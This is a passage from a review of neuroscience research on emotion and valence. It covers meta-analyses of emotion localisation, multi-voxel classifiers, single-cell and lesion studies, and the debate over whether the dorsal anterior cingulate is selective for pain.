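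The two meta-analyses' results conflict less than their conclusions do. A region might appear in 40% of fear contrasts and 20% of contrasts for each other emotion, where chance would give 5%. Vytal and Hamann would report that the region distinguishes fear from the other emotions. Lindquist, Wager and colleagues could agree and call the region selective for fear, but not specific to it, because it also responds to the other emotions. Vytal and Hamann's own lists include the left amygdala for fear, anger and disgust.

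The 2012 result is therefore strong evidence against a one-to-one match between emotions and the regions most often proposed for them. It is much weaker evidence for constructionism, because almost any overlap between emotions fits that view. Lindquist, Wager and colleagues acknowledge that they were comparing a hypothesis with very specific requirements to one with flexible requirements, although they tried to choose analyses that favoured the locationists.

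These meta-analyses also did not test Panksepp's proposal directly, because they concentrated on single regions. Suppose fear uses regions A and B, anger uses B and C, and disgust uses A and C. No region is specific to one emotion, but each emotion uses a different pair. An analysis that examines regions one at a time would count this as evidence against locationism.

The journal published the 2012 paper alongside commentaries by other researchers. The reply, *What are emotions and how are they created in the brain?* (Lindquist, Wager and colleagues, 2012), addressed whether a theory of basic emotions needs localisation at all, whether better analytic tools would reveal it, and whether other kinds of measurement support basic emotions. It also revisited whether the original data supported the main hypotheses of construction. As the example of A, B and C suggests, an emotion could be biologically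 basic without having its own brain region. *A Bayesian Model of Category-Specific Emotional Brain Responses* later took up the empirical question about tools by looking for patterns across the whole brain.

### Three hypotheses about valence

In 2016, Lindquist and colleagues moved from studying emotion categories to studying positive and negative valence. Their database held 397 studies published from 1993 to 2011, with 914 contrasts and 6,827 participants. Their tests used about half of the contrasts. Of these, 110 compared positive with neutral, 255 compared negative with neutral, and only 81 compared positive and negative directly (36 tested for more activity in the positive condition and 45 for more in the negative).

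They used these to test the bipolar, bivalent and affective workspace views:

| Hypothesis | Prediction | What they looked for | What they found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bipolar | Activity rises or falls steadily from bad through neutral to good | Voxels with more frequent peaks for good against bad than for good against neutral, and the same for bad | One area for good, in the ventromedial prefrontal and anterior cingulate cortex; none for bad |
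| Bivalent | Some regions respond only to good and others only to bad | Voxels with more frequent peaks for good against bad than for bad against neutral, and the reverse | None |
| Affective workspace | The same regions respond to both | Voxels with frequent peaks for good against neutral and for bad against neutral | Many, including the amygdala, anterior insula, ventral striatum and thalamus |

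The bipolar test compares good with bad because the two ends of a scale are further apart than either is from the middle, so a region that tracks the scale should stand out most in that comparison. For both the bipolar and bivalent tests, Lindquist and colleagues first removed every voxel that responded to both good and bad.

Within the overlap, the left amygdala and left anterior insula appeared more often when studies compared negative with positive, and no voxel showed the reverse pattern. Lindquist and colleagues treat this as a relative preference, which may arise because negative stimuli are often more arousing or attract more attention.

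They also trained a classifier, which could in principle use the whole brain at once, to tell positive contrasts from negative ones. In each of 100 random splits, it learned from 80 maps of each kind and predicted the valence of 20 more of each. Its average accuracy was 52%, which is no better than guessing.

Lindquist and colleagues concluded that valence depends on a flexible, valence-general workspace and that separate positive and negative systems are not a viable account. The overlap itself is convincing. If the amygdala responded only to bad things, positive-versus-neutral comparisons would produce peaks there much less often than negative-versus-neutral comparisons. The two rates are close, at 22% and 26%, and the gap between them is smaller than its standard error.

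The failures of the other two hypotheses are less informative. Testing bipolarity properly requires data on both increases and decreases, and the database had no decreases, so Lindquist and colleagues describe the prefrontal area as only a candidate. The bivalent test had little statistical power. If a region responded only to good things and appeared in 15% of the 36 relevant contrasts (a typical rate for the regions in the overlap) and 5% of the 255 negative ones (the background rate), the difference would be 10 percentage points, with a standard error of about 6. A whole-brain search would often miss a signal that weak.

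The test of the workspace hypothesis was also easier to pass. The hypothesis predicts that the same regions respond to both good and bad, and that cells in those regions take on different roles in different contexts. The meta-analysis tested only the first prediction. The overlap it found could also come from regions that respond to arousal regardless of valence, a possibility that Lindquist and colleagues accept.

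### A larger database and a better classifier

Atzil, Satpute and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of sociality and affective valence on brain activation*, asked whether the brain responds differently to good or bad things when they involve other people. They analysed 614 contrasts from 493 studies from 1992 to 2019, with 7,801 participants. Social and non-social stimuli both activated the amygdala, hypothalamus, anterior cingulate and insula, regions involved in regulating the body. Social stimuli also activated the medial prefrontal and posterior cingulate cortex, which other researchers have linked to prediction and to thinking about other minds.

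Atzil and colleagues' classifier could distinguish pleasant from unpleasant, so the 2016 classifier's failure doesn't show that published peaks contain no information about valence. Atzil and colleagues had more studies and used a different, Bayesian classifier, and either difference could explain why theirs succeeded. Satpute and colleagues had already used a Bayesian model of peaks to identify which sense an experiment had stimulated, so peak coordinates can contain usable patterns.

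However, the classifier failed for the most social stimuli. Atzil and colleagues suggest that highly social situations may matter equally to people whether they are pleasant or unpleasant. That would fit the idea that the evaluation of good and bad varies with context, but the classifier may also have failed because it had fewer contrasts to learn from. It also couldn't tell social from non-social states, even though the maps showed extra activity for social ones, so a failure to classify is a poor guide to whether two conditions differ in the brain.

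### From "no specific region" to "no dedicated circuit"

The step from these results to the claim that valence has no dedicated circuits depends on what happens inside a voxel. Take two equal groups of cells, A and B, that lie side by side. The table gives the change in each group's activity from neutral, first for something good and then for something bad:

| Arrangement | Group A | Group B | Voxel average |
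|---|---|---|---|
| Separate good cells and bad cells | +4, 0 | 0, +4 | +2, +2 |
| One bipolar scale plus a response to intensity | +6, −2 | −2, +6 | +2, +2 |
| No valence signal, only a response to intensity | +2, +2 | +2, +2 | +2, +2 |
| Cells that swap roles between contexts | +4, 0 or 0, +4 | 0, +4 or +4, 0 | +2, +2 |

Every row looks valence-general when a method averages over the voxel. Researchers could identify the bipolar scale and the pure response to intensity by recording from the two groups separately in a single context. To tell cells with fixed roles from cells that swap roles, they would also have to follow the same cells across contexts. A meta-analysis of peaks can do neither, and its kernels average over far more than one voxel.

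Intermingled cells can still form separate systems. In the human retina, cones most sensitive to long wavelengths sit among cones most sensitive to medium ones. A scan that blurred the retina over a few millimetres would show no separate areas for red and green, even though the difference between the two kinds of cone lets people tell those colours apart. Single-cell recordings in monkeys have found neurons that respond more strongly to reward and neurons that respond more strongly to punishment within the same regions.

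Lindquist and colleagues know about these recordings. They argue that it no longer makes sense to ask whether the brain has a "positive system" and a "negative system" if cells that respond to good things, bad things or both are scattered through the same tissue and excite or inhibit one another. This is partly a disagreement about the word "system". They are right if a system has to occupy its own tissue. But if a system is a set of cells with its own inputs and effects, it can share tissue with another, and only evidence about connections and causes can show whether it exists.

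The meta-analyses rule out a large region that responds often to one valence and hardly ever to the other, at least among the regions that many studies report. This is useful because researchers had described some of these areas as an "aversion network". The meta-analyses could have missed small nuclei, circuits that depend on the timing of activity, and signals that work through decreases in activity. They could also have missed a system for monetary reward or loss, since the 2016 database left such studies out.

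The same limits apply to the affective workspace hypothesis. Its most distinctive claim is that cells switch roles between contexts, and Lindquist and colleagues concede that brain imaging appears unable to test this.

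## What patterns, single cells and lesions show that the meta-analyses could not

When good cells and bad cells share a voxel, as in the earlier table, the difference between them can disappear from the average. If 50 of a voxel's 100 cells fire 10 spikes each only for pleasant events, and the other 50 fire 10 spikes each only for unpleasant events, the total is 500 spikes in both conditions.

In practice, the two groups will rarely balance exactly. If each of N cells is equally likely to belong to either group, the voxel's totals for good and bad typically differ by about 2/√N of its average total. That is 20% for 100 cells but only 1% for 40,000, which is a more realistic number for a voxel. A 1% difference in one voxel is too small to be much use, but a classifier can combine slight biases from thousands of voxels. This is one reason neuroscientists turned to multi-voxel pattern analysis,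 which trains a classifier on the pattern of activity across many voxels instead of testing each voxel separately. Chance imbalances would differ between brains, so a classifier that works on people whose data it wasn't trained on must rely on some larger-scale difference.

### Good and bad cells in the amygdala

Electrodes can record the cells individually. In *The primate amygdala represents the positive and negative value of visual stimuli during learning* (2006), Paton, Belova and colleagues showed monkeys abstract images, one followed by a drink and another by a puff of air to the face. Some amygdala cells responded more strongly to the image that predicted the drink, and others to the image that predicted the puff. When the researchers swapped the outcomes, many cells changed their responses to match, about as quickly as the monkeys learned the new pairings.

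The swap shows that the appearance of the images can't explain the responses, which is part of the minimum standard that Mohanta and Tye set for valence cells. It also shows that a cell can keep its role while the images that activate it change, which counts against the idea that amygdala cells have no lasting preference for good or bad. But the test was narrow because it used only one drink and one air puff. A cell that responds to the prospect of a drink may not respond to other good things, so researchers would need to test several kinds of reward and punishment to rule out separate channels for each.

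The two kinds of cell lay intermixed in the same tissue, as in the imaginary voxel. They can also have different effects. Namburi, Beyeler and colleagues (2015), in *A circuit mechanism for differentiating positive and negative associations*, studied two groups of cells in the mouse basolateral amygdala. One group sends its output to the nucleus accumbens, which is involved in reward, and the other to the central amygdala, which helps produce defensive behaviour. The team used optogenetics, in which light activates or silences cells that carry a light-sensitive protein. Mice worked to switch on light that activated the first group and tried to avoid light that activated the second. Learning to fear a tone strengthened inputs to the cells that project to the central amygdala and weakened inputs to those that project to the accumbens. Learning that a tone predicted sugar had the opposite effect.

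The two groups share tissue, but each has its own output and its own effect on behaviour, so they count as separate systems for purposes of control.

Scans can still separate more than a simple comparison of good with bad suggests. Mattek, Burr and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying the Representational Structure of Affect Using fMRI*, scanned 26 people as they looked at faces, scenes and sentences that were pleasant, unpleasant, neutral or ambiguous. They tested each voxel for four patterns of response:

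| Pattern | Pleasant | Unpleasant | Ambiguous | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valence | +1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Arousal | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Positivity | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Negativity | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Most studies test only the first two patterns or only the last two, depending on which theory the researchers prefer. Mattek and colleagues needed all four to describe their results. They found a gradient of valence along the fusiform gyrus, a strip on the underside of the brain. Within each amygdala, one sub-region tracked arousal and another tracked negativity. An analysis treating the amygdala as one region would have mixed these responses.

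The ambiguous condition could also help reveal a mixed voxel. If an ambiguous event fully activated both groups of cells in the opening example, the voxel would produce 1,000 spikes, twice as many as for a purely good or bad event. A voxel that responded only to intensity would not show this increase if the events were equally intense.

### Classifying emotions from patterns

*A Bayesian Model of Category-Specific Emotional Brain Responses* tested whether patterns across the whole brain could identify an emotion when single regions could not. The study used 377 activation maps from 148 studies with 2,159 participants. It modelled each emotion as 31 to 52 centres of activity, with the peaks reported by individual studies scattered around them. Given the peaks from a new study, the model calculates how probable they would be under each emotion and picks the emotion with the highest probability.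 This is a formal version of reverse inference, because it infers the emotion from brain activity, whereas the usual brain map shows the activity found during a known emotion.

The researchers left out one study at a time, fitted the model to the rest, and used it to classify the omitted study. It was right 66% of the time on average, compared with 20% for guessing. Its accuracy was 86% for fear, 76% for disgust, 65% for sadness, 59% for happiness and 43% for anger. Two simpler classifiers were right 35% and 33% of the time. One advantage of the model was that it used information about which areas were active together, which an ordinary density map leaves out.

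Part of this success could have come from the methods used to produce each emotion. For example, 90% of the fear studies used visual images, but only 50% of the sadness studies did. A classifier given only the type of stimulus reached 32%. However, the main model still reached 61% after the researchers controlled for how each study induced emotion, so differences in method probably explain only a small part of the result. The high score for fear is harder to interpret because the model also labelled 20% of the other maps as fear, and because researchers who study fear tend to use a narrow range of methods, which makes their maps more alike.

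The same study largely failed to distinguish positive from negative valence. In the cortex, happiness and disgust had similar profiles, while disgust and fear, which are both unpleasant and intense, had very different ones. The researchers compare valence to loudness, which matters a great deal to listeners even though the brain has no separate systems for loud and soft sounds. The comparison is a good reason not to assume that an important distinction needs two systems. But the brain does represent loudness, so it could also represent good and bad on a common scale that doesn't determine which large regions become active. As described above, Atzil and colleagues later did separate pleasant from unpleasant, using a larger set of studies.

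Meta-analytic maps combine data from many people, but Philip Kragel and Kevin LaBar trained classifiers on scans of individuals experiencing different emotions. In *Decoding Spontaneous Emotional States in the Human Brain*, the same group applied such classifiers to scans of people resting with nothing to look at. Their brain activity moved reliably among several of the emotion patterns, which suggests that the classifiers had learned more than the properties of particular films or pieces of music. The group took the results as support for theories in which separable brain activity represents each emotion category. They left open whether that activity comes from innate circuits, a series of judgments about the situation, or learned concepts.

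LaBar has since presented a larger study, described in the Cognitive Neuroscience Society's *Mapping Emotions in the Brain Beyond Localization* (2026). The team scanned 136 people while they watched 150 film clips chosen to produce 15 emotional states. A classifier identified all 15 states in people whose scans were not used to train it. Emotion categories described the patterns better than valence and arousal alone, and the best accuracy required at least seven dimensions. Valence and arousal could still be decoded from the same scans. So valence seems to be one component of a richer pattern, which the meta-analysis could easily have missed when its classification failed.

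### What an accurate classifier has found

Saarimäki (2016), in *Discrete Neural Signatures of Basic Emotions*, also classified emotions from patterns, and found that emotions which felt similar had similar patterns. Clark-Polner, Johnson and Barrett (2016) replied in *Multivoxel pattern analysis does not provide evidence to support the existence of basic emotions* that a classifier's accuracy does not show it has found a fingerprint, meaning a pattern that is present whenever the emotion is. They did not dispute the accuracy itself, and Barrett is a co-author of the Bayesian model that reached 66%.

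A classifier can tell two emotions apart even when no region is active in every instance of either one. Suppose each instance of fear activates one of three regions, A, B or C, with equal probability, and each instance of anger does the same with D, E or F. A classifier that adds up the activity in A, B and C and subtracts the activity in D, E and F will be right every time. The average fear pattern has one-third activity in each of A, B and C, but no instance of fear looks like that, and two instances of fear picked at random have a two-thirds chance of sharing no active region. Barrett (2017) compares such an average to the average American family size of 3.14 people, which no actual family has.

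Defenders of emotion signatures can rightly reply that something must connect regions A, B and C, or fear would not be predictable in new people and new studies. But predictions would be equally accurate whether the connection is a dedicated fear circuit that can recruit any of the three regions, or only that researchers and participants apply the word "fear" to three kinds of situation.

At the 2026 symposium where LaBar spoke, Ajay Satpute presented scans comparing different instances of fear. People watched clips about heights, spiders and social threats, such as an encounter with an aggressive police officer. They reported fear in all three cases, but the activation patterns overlapped very little, according to the Cognitive Neuroscience Society's *Down the Rashomon Hole* (2026). This makes a single strong fear pattern unlikely, though the three situations could still share a weak component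 beneath their larger differences.

Barrett also points out that different studies produce different patterns for the same emotion, even when each classifier is accurate. *Comparing supervised and unsupervised approaches to emotion categorization* makes the same observation, and adds that measurements of heart rate and other bodily responses vary in this way even between studies with the same methods and stimuli. This variation is a problem for treating one published pattern as the signature of anger, but it is weaker evidence that anger itself varies. When many voxels carry similar information, a classifier can do equally well with many sets of weights, and small chance differences in the data determine which set it finds. *A critique of multi-voxel pattern analysis* reports that the learned patterns vary from one run to the next, and concludes that the method does not reliably show what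 information the brain uses or where that information is.

The dispute also applies to valence, because a classifier that separates pleasant from unpleasant may be combining separate signals for things such as food, friendship and money. The pattern it finds may also reflect a concept instead of a feeling. A study from Kragel's laboratory, summarised in eScienceCommons' *How the brain charts emotion in a map-like way* (2026), found that the hippocampus and ventromedial prefrontal cortex represent emotion concepts by how pleasant and how intense they are. This is semantic valence, which a person could represent while feeling nothing.

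### Reward signals almost everywhere

Vickery, Chun and Lee (2011), in *Ubiquity and Specificity of Reinforcement Signals throughout the Human Brain*, scanned people while they played simple games such as matching pennies against a computer. Ordinary voxel-by-voxel tests found differences between wins and losses in a limited set of regions, but pattern classifiers could distinguish wins from losses in most of the brain. This value signal concerns the outcome of a game, which is closer to the reward in reinforcement learning than to the valence of a photograph.

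Recordings from single cells in mice show a similar pattern. In *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour* (2025), the International Brain Laboratory, a collaboration of neuroscience groups, recorded from hundreds of brain areas while mice turned a small wheel to move a visual pattern to the centre of a screen. The mice received water for a correct choice, and a burst of noise and a delay for a wrong one. Signals related to the visual pattern appeared in a fairly restricted set of areas, while responses to the reward were widespread.

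These results show that information about reward doesn't stay inside a dedicated circuit. They also make reverse inference riskier, since a reward signal in one region is unsurprising if most regions have one. But they don't show that most regions work out whether an outcome is good. Some of the activity probably reflects movement and arousal, since a mouse that receives water starts to lick and a person who wins may become more alert. The rest may be copies of signals computed elsewhere, such as those from dopamine cells, a small group in the midbrain whose fibres reach large parts of the brain.

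If one of 100 regions computed whether an outcome was good and sent the answer to the other 99, a classifier would find the signal in all 100. Damaging the source would remove the signal everywhere, while damaging any other region would remove it only there. Recordings of the intact system may not show which region is the source, so researchers have to intervene.

### Damage and stimulation

S.M., the person with damage to both amygdalae who reported no fear around snakes and spiders, did report fear in a later experiment. In *Fear and panic in humans with bilateral amygdala damage*, Feinstein, Buzza and colleagues (2013) asked her and two other people with the same kind of damage to inhale air containing 35% carbon dioxide, which creates a feeling of suffocation. All three panicked and reported fear, while most of the healthy people who took the same test did not panic. This counts against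 the idea that the amygdala is where the brain produces fear, for which S.M.'s case had seemed to be strong evidence.

So the amygdala is not necessary for fear in general. It probably helps the brain recognise external threats, such as a snake, while carbon dioxide in the blood triggers fear by another route. If researchers had tested S.M. only with snakes, they would have concluded that fear requires the amygdala. Researchers could make the same mistake when they ablate a component of a language model, because the component may matter for one kind of prompt and not for another.

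The case is weaker evidence about valence than about fear. S.M. found suffocation terrifying, so at least one route to a strongly negative state works without the amygdala. This is consistent with several partly independent sources of negative evaluation, but also with a common scale of good and bad located elsewhere that receives input from the amygdala and other regions.

Stimulation can show what a small part of a system can do, whereas lesions show what the system needs. Kent Berridge and his colleagues have injected drugs into rats' brains to look for places where the drugs increase pleasure. They measure "liking" by the rat's facial reactions to a sweet taste, such as licking its lips, which human babies also show. In one spot of about a cubic millimetre in the nucleus accumbens, an opioid drug makes these reactions more frequent. In much of the surrounding tissue, the same drug makes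 rats eat more without making them like the taste more. Berridge calls such spots hedonic hotspots, and treats the motivation to eat as a separate process, "wanting".

The ventral pallidum, which receives signals from the accumbens, contains another hotspot. After damage there, rats respond to sugar with the gapes and head shakes they normally make to bitter tastes. This is better evidence of a role in evaluation than a change in how much they eat would be, because the response to the same taste goes from positive to negative.

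The spheres in the meta-analyses by Lindquist's group would blur a hotspot into the tissue around it. A human hotspot would presumably be larger than a rat's, but one sphere would still cover a good deal of the surrounding tissue. The two lines of evidence are therefore compatible. Information about reward can be available almost everywhere while only a few small places can increase pleasure.

The distinction between liking and wanting may also apply to larger networks. In the 2026 symposium abstracts, Patrik Vuilleumier describes scans of people watching films and playing video games. Two systems seemed to encode valence, one linked to liking and the other to wanting. If that is right, the brain does not represent even "good" as a single quantity.

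### The eye-puff study

In *Conserved brain-wide emergence of emotional response from sensory experience*, Kauvar, Richman and Liu (2025) combined brain-wide recording with an intervention. They blew puffs of air at the eyes of people and mice. Both species blinked immediately and then kept their eyes partly closed for a longer period. People described the puffs as unpleasant. In mice, this partial closure built up over a series of eight puffs and faded slowly. The mice also became less interested in a reward, which, together with the eye closure, suggests that the puffs had put them in a lasting negative state.

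Next, the team gave both species ketamine, an anaesthetic that can separate awareness of an event from the feelings it usually causes. In the first group of four people and five mice, the quick reflexive blink remained, but the longer closure, apparently an emotional response, shrank. People still noticed the puffs but minded them much less, and one called them "entertaining".

The team recorded from people with epilepsy who already had brain electrodes for medical reasons, and from individual cells in mice. In both species, each puff produced a fast signal across much of the brain, followed by slower, longer-lasting activity that was also widespread. Ketamine left most of the fast signal intact but shortened the slower activity. In people, neither ordinary blinks nor the sound of the machine when it pointed away from them produced the same pattern.

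For the mice, the researchers subtracted activity before a series of puffs from activity after it. This gave them a direction across all the cells they were recording, to which cells in many regions contributed. The position x along this direction rose with each puff and took tens of seconds to return to normal. They modelled it with two time constants, one for the rise towards a maximum S during a puff and one for the decay after it:

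$$\frac{dx}{dt} = \frac{S - x}{\tau_{broadcast}} \;\text{ during a puff}, \qquad \frac{dx}{dt} = -\frac{x}{\tau_{persist}} \;\text{ afterwards}$$

Puffs came about three seconds apart. If τ_persist were 10 seconds, about 74% of the state would remain when the next puff arrived, so the effects would add up. If it were 1 second, only 5% would remain, and the state would start almost from zero at each puff. The researchers reproduced the effect of ketamine by changing τ_persist alone. Versions of the model that changed the size of the input or the speed of the rise fitted poorly.

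This is much better evidence about control than a map of active regions, but it has two important gaps. First, ketamine acts on the whole brain and also shortened the activity that followed a neutral tone, so it may weaken the brain's general ability to hold on to a signal. Second, lasting activity could be necessary for an unpleasant state without being what makes it unpleasant, just as a radio's loudspeaker is necessary for hearing a sad song but doesn't make the song sad.

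The study also had no pleasant stimulus. The direction in the mice separates the period after the puffs from the period before them, so it could track negative valence, arousal or discomfort in the eye. A series of small rewards would help to settle this. If activity along the same direction also rose after rewards, it would not be a valence signal.

The human recordings also came from a selected group. Of 14 people who completed comparable tests, the team analysed the seven whose late eye closure fell significantly under ketamine and then recovered. The recordings therefore can't show how common the effect is, though the selection was a sensible way to study the brain activity that accompanies it, and some of the others were taking medicines that may have blocked it. Some regions, including the amygdala, also had few electrodes.

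### Where researchers stood in 2025 and 2026

Other neuroscientists admired the method but disagreed about what it had measured. In The Transmitter's *Eye puffs prompt separable sensory, affective brain responses in mice, people* (2025), Joseph LeDoux objected that nobody can show that a mouse's state is comparable to a human feeling. Luiz Pessoa doubted that a puff of air is enough to cause an emotion in people. Ralph Adolphs wanted to know whether unpleasant pictures, sounds and smells produce the same activity. Meryl Malezieux was convinced that the later state was emotional but thought testing positive emotions would be interesting. Karl Deisseroth, who led the study, replied that the participants had described an emotional response. He also argued that removing the sustained activity blocks the emotion. Barrett answered "Sort of", according to Central Florida Public Media's *To get from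 experience to emotion, the brain hits sustain* (2025).

Much of this disagreement is about the word "emotion". The Transmitter's *Emotion research has a communication conundrum* (2025) collected answers from 13 experts and found no agreed definition. Some use the word for any response that is good or bad, arousing, lasting and able to affect several behaviours. Others require conscious experience, or an interpretation of the situation. One expert argued that two scientific traditions in the field use the same words for different things, so no experiment can settle even its most basic questions. Questions about valence depend less on how "emotion" is defined, because several of the critics would call the response to an air puff "affective", which already implies that it is good or bad for the animal.

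Researchers agreed more about location. Bonar and Lindquist, writing from the constructionist side in *The Brain and Emotion*, say that few affective neuroscientists still believe in a strong match between emotions and single regions. The speakers at the 2026 symposium came from several theoretical camps, but all described emotion as involving widely distributed activity. They disagreed about whether that activity forms stable categories, reflects several simpler components such as novelty and bodily sensation, or changes with each situation. Mohith Varma, who wrote the Cognitive Neuroscience Society's account of the session, wanted to know afterward which of the active regions are necessary for an emotion.

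## The claim that one brain region is selective for pain

Testing whether a region is necessary for pain requires studying damage or stimulation, so most researchers who scan people rely on a weaker argument. They see activity in a region, recall that earlier studies found activity there during pain, and conclude that their participants felt something like pain. This is a reverse inference, from brain activity back to a mental process. Poldrack, in *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?* (2006), pointed out that such inferences are not deductively valid but can still provide some information. He used Bayes' rule and a database of published scans to estimate how much.

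### What activity in a region tells you

Suppose a region is active in 60% of studies of pain and 25% of other studies. Bayes' rule gives the probability that a study involved pain, given that the region was active:

$$P(\text{pain} \mid \text{active}) = \frac{P(\text{active} \mid \text{pain})\,P(\text{pain})}{P(\text{active} \mid \text{pain})\,P(\text{pain}) + P(\text{active} \mid \text{other})\,P(\text{other})}$$

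If half of all studies involve pain, the probability of pain given the brain data is 0.30/(0.30 + 0.125), or 0.71. If only 5% do, it is 0.03/(0.03 + 0.2375), or 0.11. The brain data are the same in both cases, and only the prior (the probability of pain before anyone looks at the scan) has changed.

The next table adds two other imaginary regions:

| Active in pain studies | Active in other studies | Chance of pain if half of studies involve it | Chance of pain if 5% do |
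|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 25% | 0.71 | 0.11 |
| 90% | 80% | 0.53 | 0.06 |
| 20% | 1% | 0.95 | 0.51 |

The region in the second row is active in the largest share of pain studies, but it is the worst sign of pain of the three because almost any task activates it. The region in the third row is inactive in most cases of pain, but little else activates it, so activity there is meaningful evidence of pain.

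A region is selective for pain if it is more active during pain than during the alternatives researchers tested, so the result depends on which alternatives they chose. For example, a region might be active in 60% of pain studies, 20% of memory studies and 65% of fear studies. It would look selective for pain in a database with only pain and memory studies, but not after the fear studies were added, because it is active in a larger share of those.

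### Neurosynth and the 2015 paper

The dorsal anterior cingulate cortex (dACC) is a strip on the inner surface of each half of the brain, just above the fibres that join the two halves. Researchers have linked it to pain, emotion, working memory, the detection of conflict between responses, and salience (how much something stands out). In *The dorsal anterior cingulate cortex is selective for pain*, Lieberman and Eisenberger (2015) looked for the best general description of what the dACC does.

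They used Neurosynth, an automated version of the coordinate-based meta-analysis described earlier. The software collects peak coordinates and words from published papers, 10,903 of them at the time, and uses each paper's frequent words to infer its topic. It can make two maps for any term. The forward map shows where studies that use the term tend to report activity. The reverse map shows where reported activity makes a study more likely to use the term. For the reverse map, every term has a prior probability of 0.50 so that common words do not dominate rare ones.

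Lieberman and Eisenberger chose 21 terms related to pain, executive control, conflict and salience. The forward maps showed some dACC activity for each term. On the reverse maps, only "pain", "painful" and "noxious" covered much of the region. They then compared "pain", "executive", "conflict" and "salience" at eight evenly spaced points along the dACC, using Z-scores, which measure the strength of the evidence against there being no association. "Pain" passed their threshold at seven points, "conflict" at one, and "executive" and "salience" at none. Among all the psychological terms in the database, "pain" had the highest Z-score at six of the eight points.

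In 2003, Eisenberger, Lieberman and Williams reported activity in the dACC during social exclusion and concluded that being left out shares mechanisms with physical pain. This reverse inference, from brain activity to a mental process, would be much safer if the dACC were selective for pain.

### Strength of evidence and size of effect

Tal Yarkoni, who created Neurosynth, objected in two long blog posts. The second, *Still not selective* (Yarkoni, 2015), quotes most of Lieberman and Eisenberger's reply to the first.

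His main statistical complaint is that a Z-score grows with the number of studies as well as with the size of the effect. Suppose activity gives one term a probability of 0.65, estimated from 1,000 studies, and another term a probability of 0.80, estimated from 100. Tested against 0.50, their Z-scores are 9.5 and 5.9. The formula that Lieberman and Eisenberger used to compare two terms is

$$\frac{Z_1 - Z_2}{\sqrt{2}} = \frac{9.5 - 5.9}{1.41} \approx 2.5$$

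which declares the first term the significant winner, even though the second has the larger effect.

Lieberman and Eisenberger answered that they wanted to know how much evidence had accumulated, not how large the effects were. They compared judging by effect size to trusting a coin that came up heads twice over one tossed 10,000 times. They also pointed out that "motor" has 1,910 studies to pain's 410 but barely appears in the dACC's reverse map, so a large number of studies doesn't guarantee a high score. These are fair points about noisy estimates, but they don't justify the formula, because a direct test of the difference between two proportions also takes sample size into account and compares the right quantity.

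In Yarkoni's direct comparisons, pain activated the dACC more often than emotion or touch did. Pain did not differ reliably from salience, fear or autonomic control (the regulation of things like heart rate). These tests had low statistical power because they excluded studies that mentioned both topics being compared. Lieberman and Eisenberger also objected to that exclusion, since pain and fear naturally occur together.

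### Which prior, and which alternatives

The even prior makes terms easy to compare, but it is unrealistic because "pain" appears in only about 3.5% of Neurosynth's studies. If a point in the dACC scores 0.80 with a prior of 0.50, activity there multiplies the odds of pain by four. With a prior of 3.5%, the same evidence gives a probability of only 0.13. In Yarkoni's map with the real frequencies, the probability of pain was 10% or less across most of the dACC. The best single guess from activity there was "motor", which appears in about 18% of studies.

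Lieberman and Eisenberger had warned in their paper that 0.82 on Neurosynth's scale doesn't mean an 82% chance of pain. Yarkoni accepts that the real frequencies are not obviously the right prior either, because they reflect what scientists choose to study. The prior should depend on the experiment. The probability of pain should start high if a researcher has just put a hot plate on someone's arm, and low if the person is watching silent films. In both cases the prior will usually affect the conclusion more than the scan does.

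The choice of comparison categories was a bigger problem for the claim in the paper's title. Reward, fear and autonomic control are all significantly associated with parts of the dACC, but none was among the three categories the paper compared with pain. In their reply, Lieberman and Eisenberger said they had meant "selective" in the weak sense that pain activates the region more reliably than the other terms of interest do, not in the strong sense that only pain activates it. They left out fear and autonomic control because they saw them as part of the same family of distress-related processes as pain, and noted that many fear experiments use electric shocks. They were arguing against the theory that the dACC responds to pain only because pain is salient or creates conflict.

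Yarkoni replied that the same argument could be made for fear or for changes in heart rate. Pain usually causes both, so a researcher who preferred the fear account could exclude pain as a related process and claim that the dACC is selective for fear. He proposed a stricter standard, which requires a robust association with one function, negligible associations with the other readily available candidates, and an honest effort to include the main rivals. The dACC does not meet that standard for pain. Yet he agreed with Lieberman and Eisenberger that conflict, salience and cognitive control do not adequately explain what the region does, which was much of what they had wanted to show.

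He also warned that any such database favors pain, because it is easy to cause real pain in a scanner, while most "emotional" experiments show people fairly mild pictures. Lieberman and Eisenberger countered that conflict is easy to produce as well, and that ethics limits researchers to mild pain. Nobody in the exchange had data on how strong the different experiments were, so it is hard to use the database to test whether the dACC responds to bad things in general. Yarkoni found no robust activity there for "disgust", which counts against a general signal of negative valence, but pictures of rotting food may be too weak to reveal one.

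### Reading the papers by hand

In 2016 Yarkoni and Poldrack joined Wager, Atlas and six other researchers in writing *Pain in the ACC?*, a letter to the journal. They took one of the points where Lieberman and Eisenberger had found selectivity for pain and identified 647 studies that reported activity within 8 mm of it. They read the titles and abstracts of the first 240 and recorded each study's main topic. Only 12% were about pain. *The search for pain biomarkers in the human brain* reports that 19% were about attention, 12% each about emotion and memory, and 8% about language.

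Torre, Lieberman and colleagues (2016), in *Reply to Wager et al*, argued that a flaw in this analysis made the dACC's contribution to pain look too small. They called for adjusting effects for hit rate and using fair priors to calculate posterior probabilities. In their new analysis of the whole dACC, pain again had higher posterior probabilities than executive, conflict or salience processes.

They had reason to worry about base rates. In Neurosynth, roughly 350 of every 10,000 studies are about pain and 1,800 are about movement. If a region is active in 60% of the pain studies and 25% of the movement studies, it is active in 210 pain studies and 450 movement studies. The region responds to pain more than twice as often as to movement, yet a study that finds activity there is more than twice as likely to be about movement as about pain. So the 12% is a good reason not to infer pain from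 activity in the dACC, but it can't show by itself that the region has no preference for pain.

Wager and colleagues also made an argument that doesn't depend on counting papers. Researchers recording from single cells in the dACC have found cells that respond during attention, movement, foraging and the expectation of reward, but only a small minority that respond to pain. Because the region has about 550 million neurons, Wager and colleagues considered it a mistake to look for a one-word description at all. Even Lieberman and Eisenberger's maps show reward at the front and little overlap between reward and pain, an arrangement that a single label for the whole strip would hide.

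### Lesion network mapping

A similar dispute concerns lesion network mapping, another pooled method. Researchers use it to try to explain why damage in very different parts of the brain can cause the same symptom. According to The Transmitter's *Methodological flaw may upend network mapping tool*, they use a reference map of connections from healthy people to look up which other regions normally work together with the site of each patient's damage. They then combine the results from all patients with the condition into one network.

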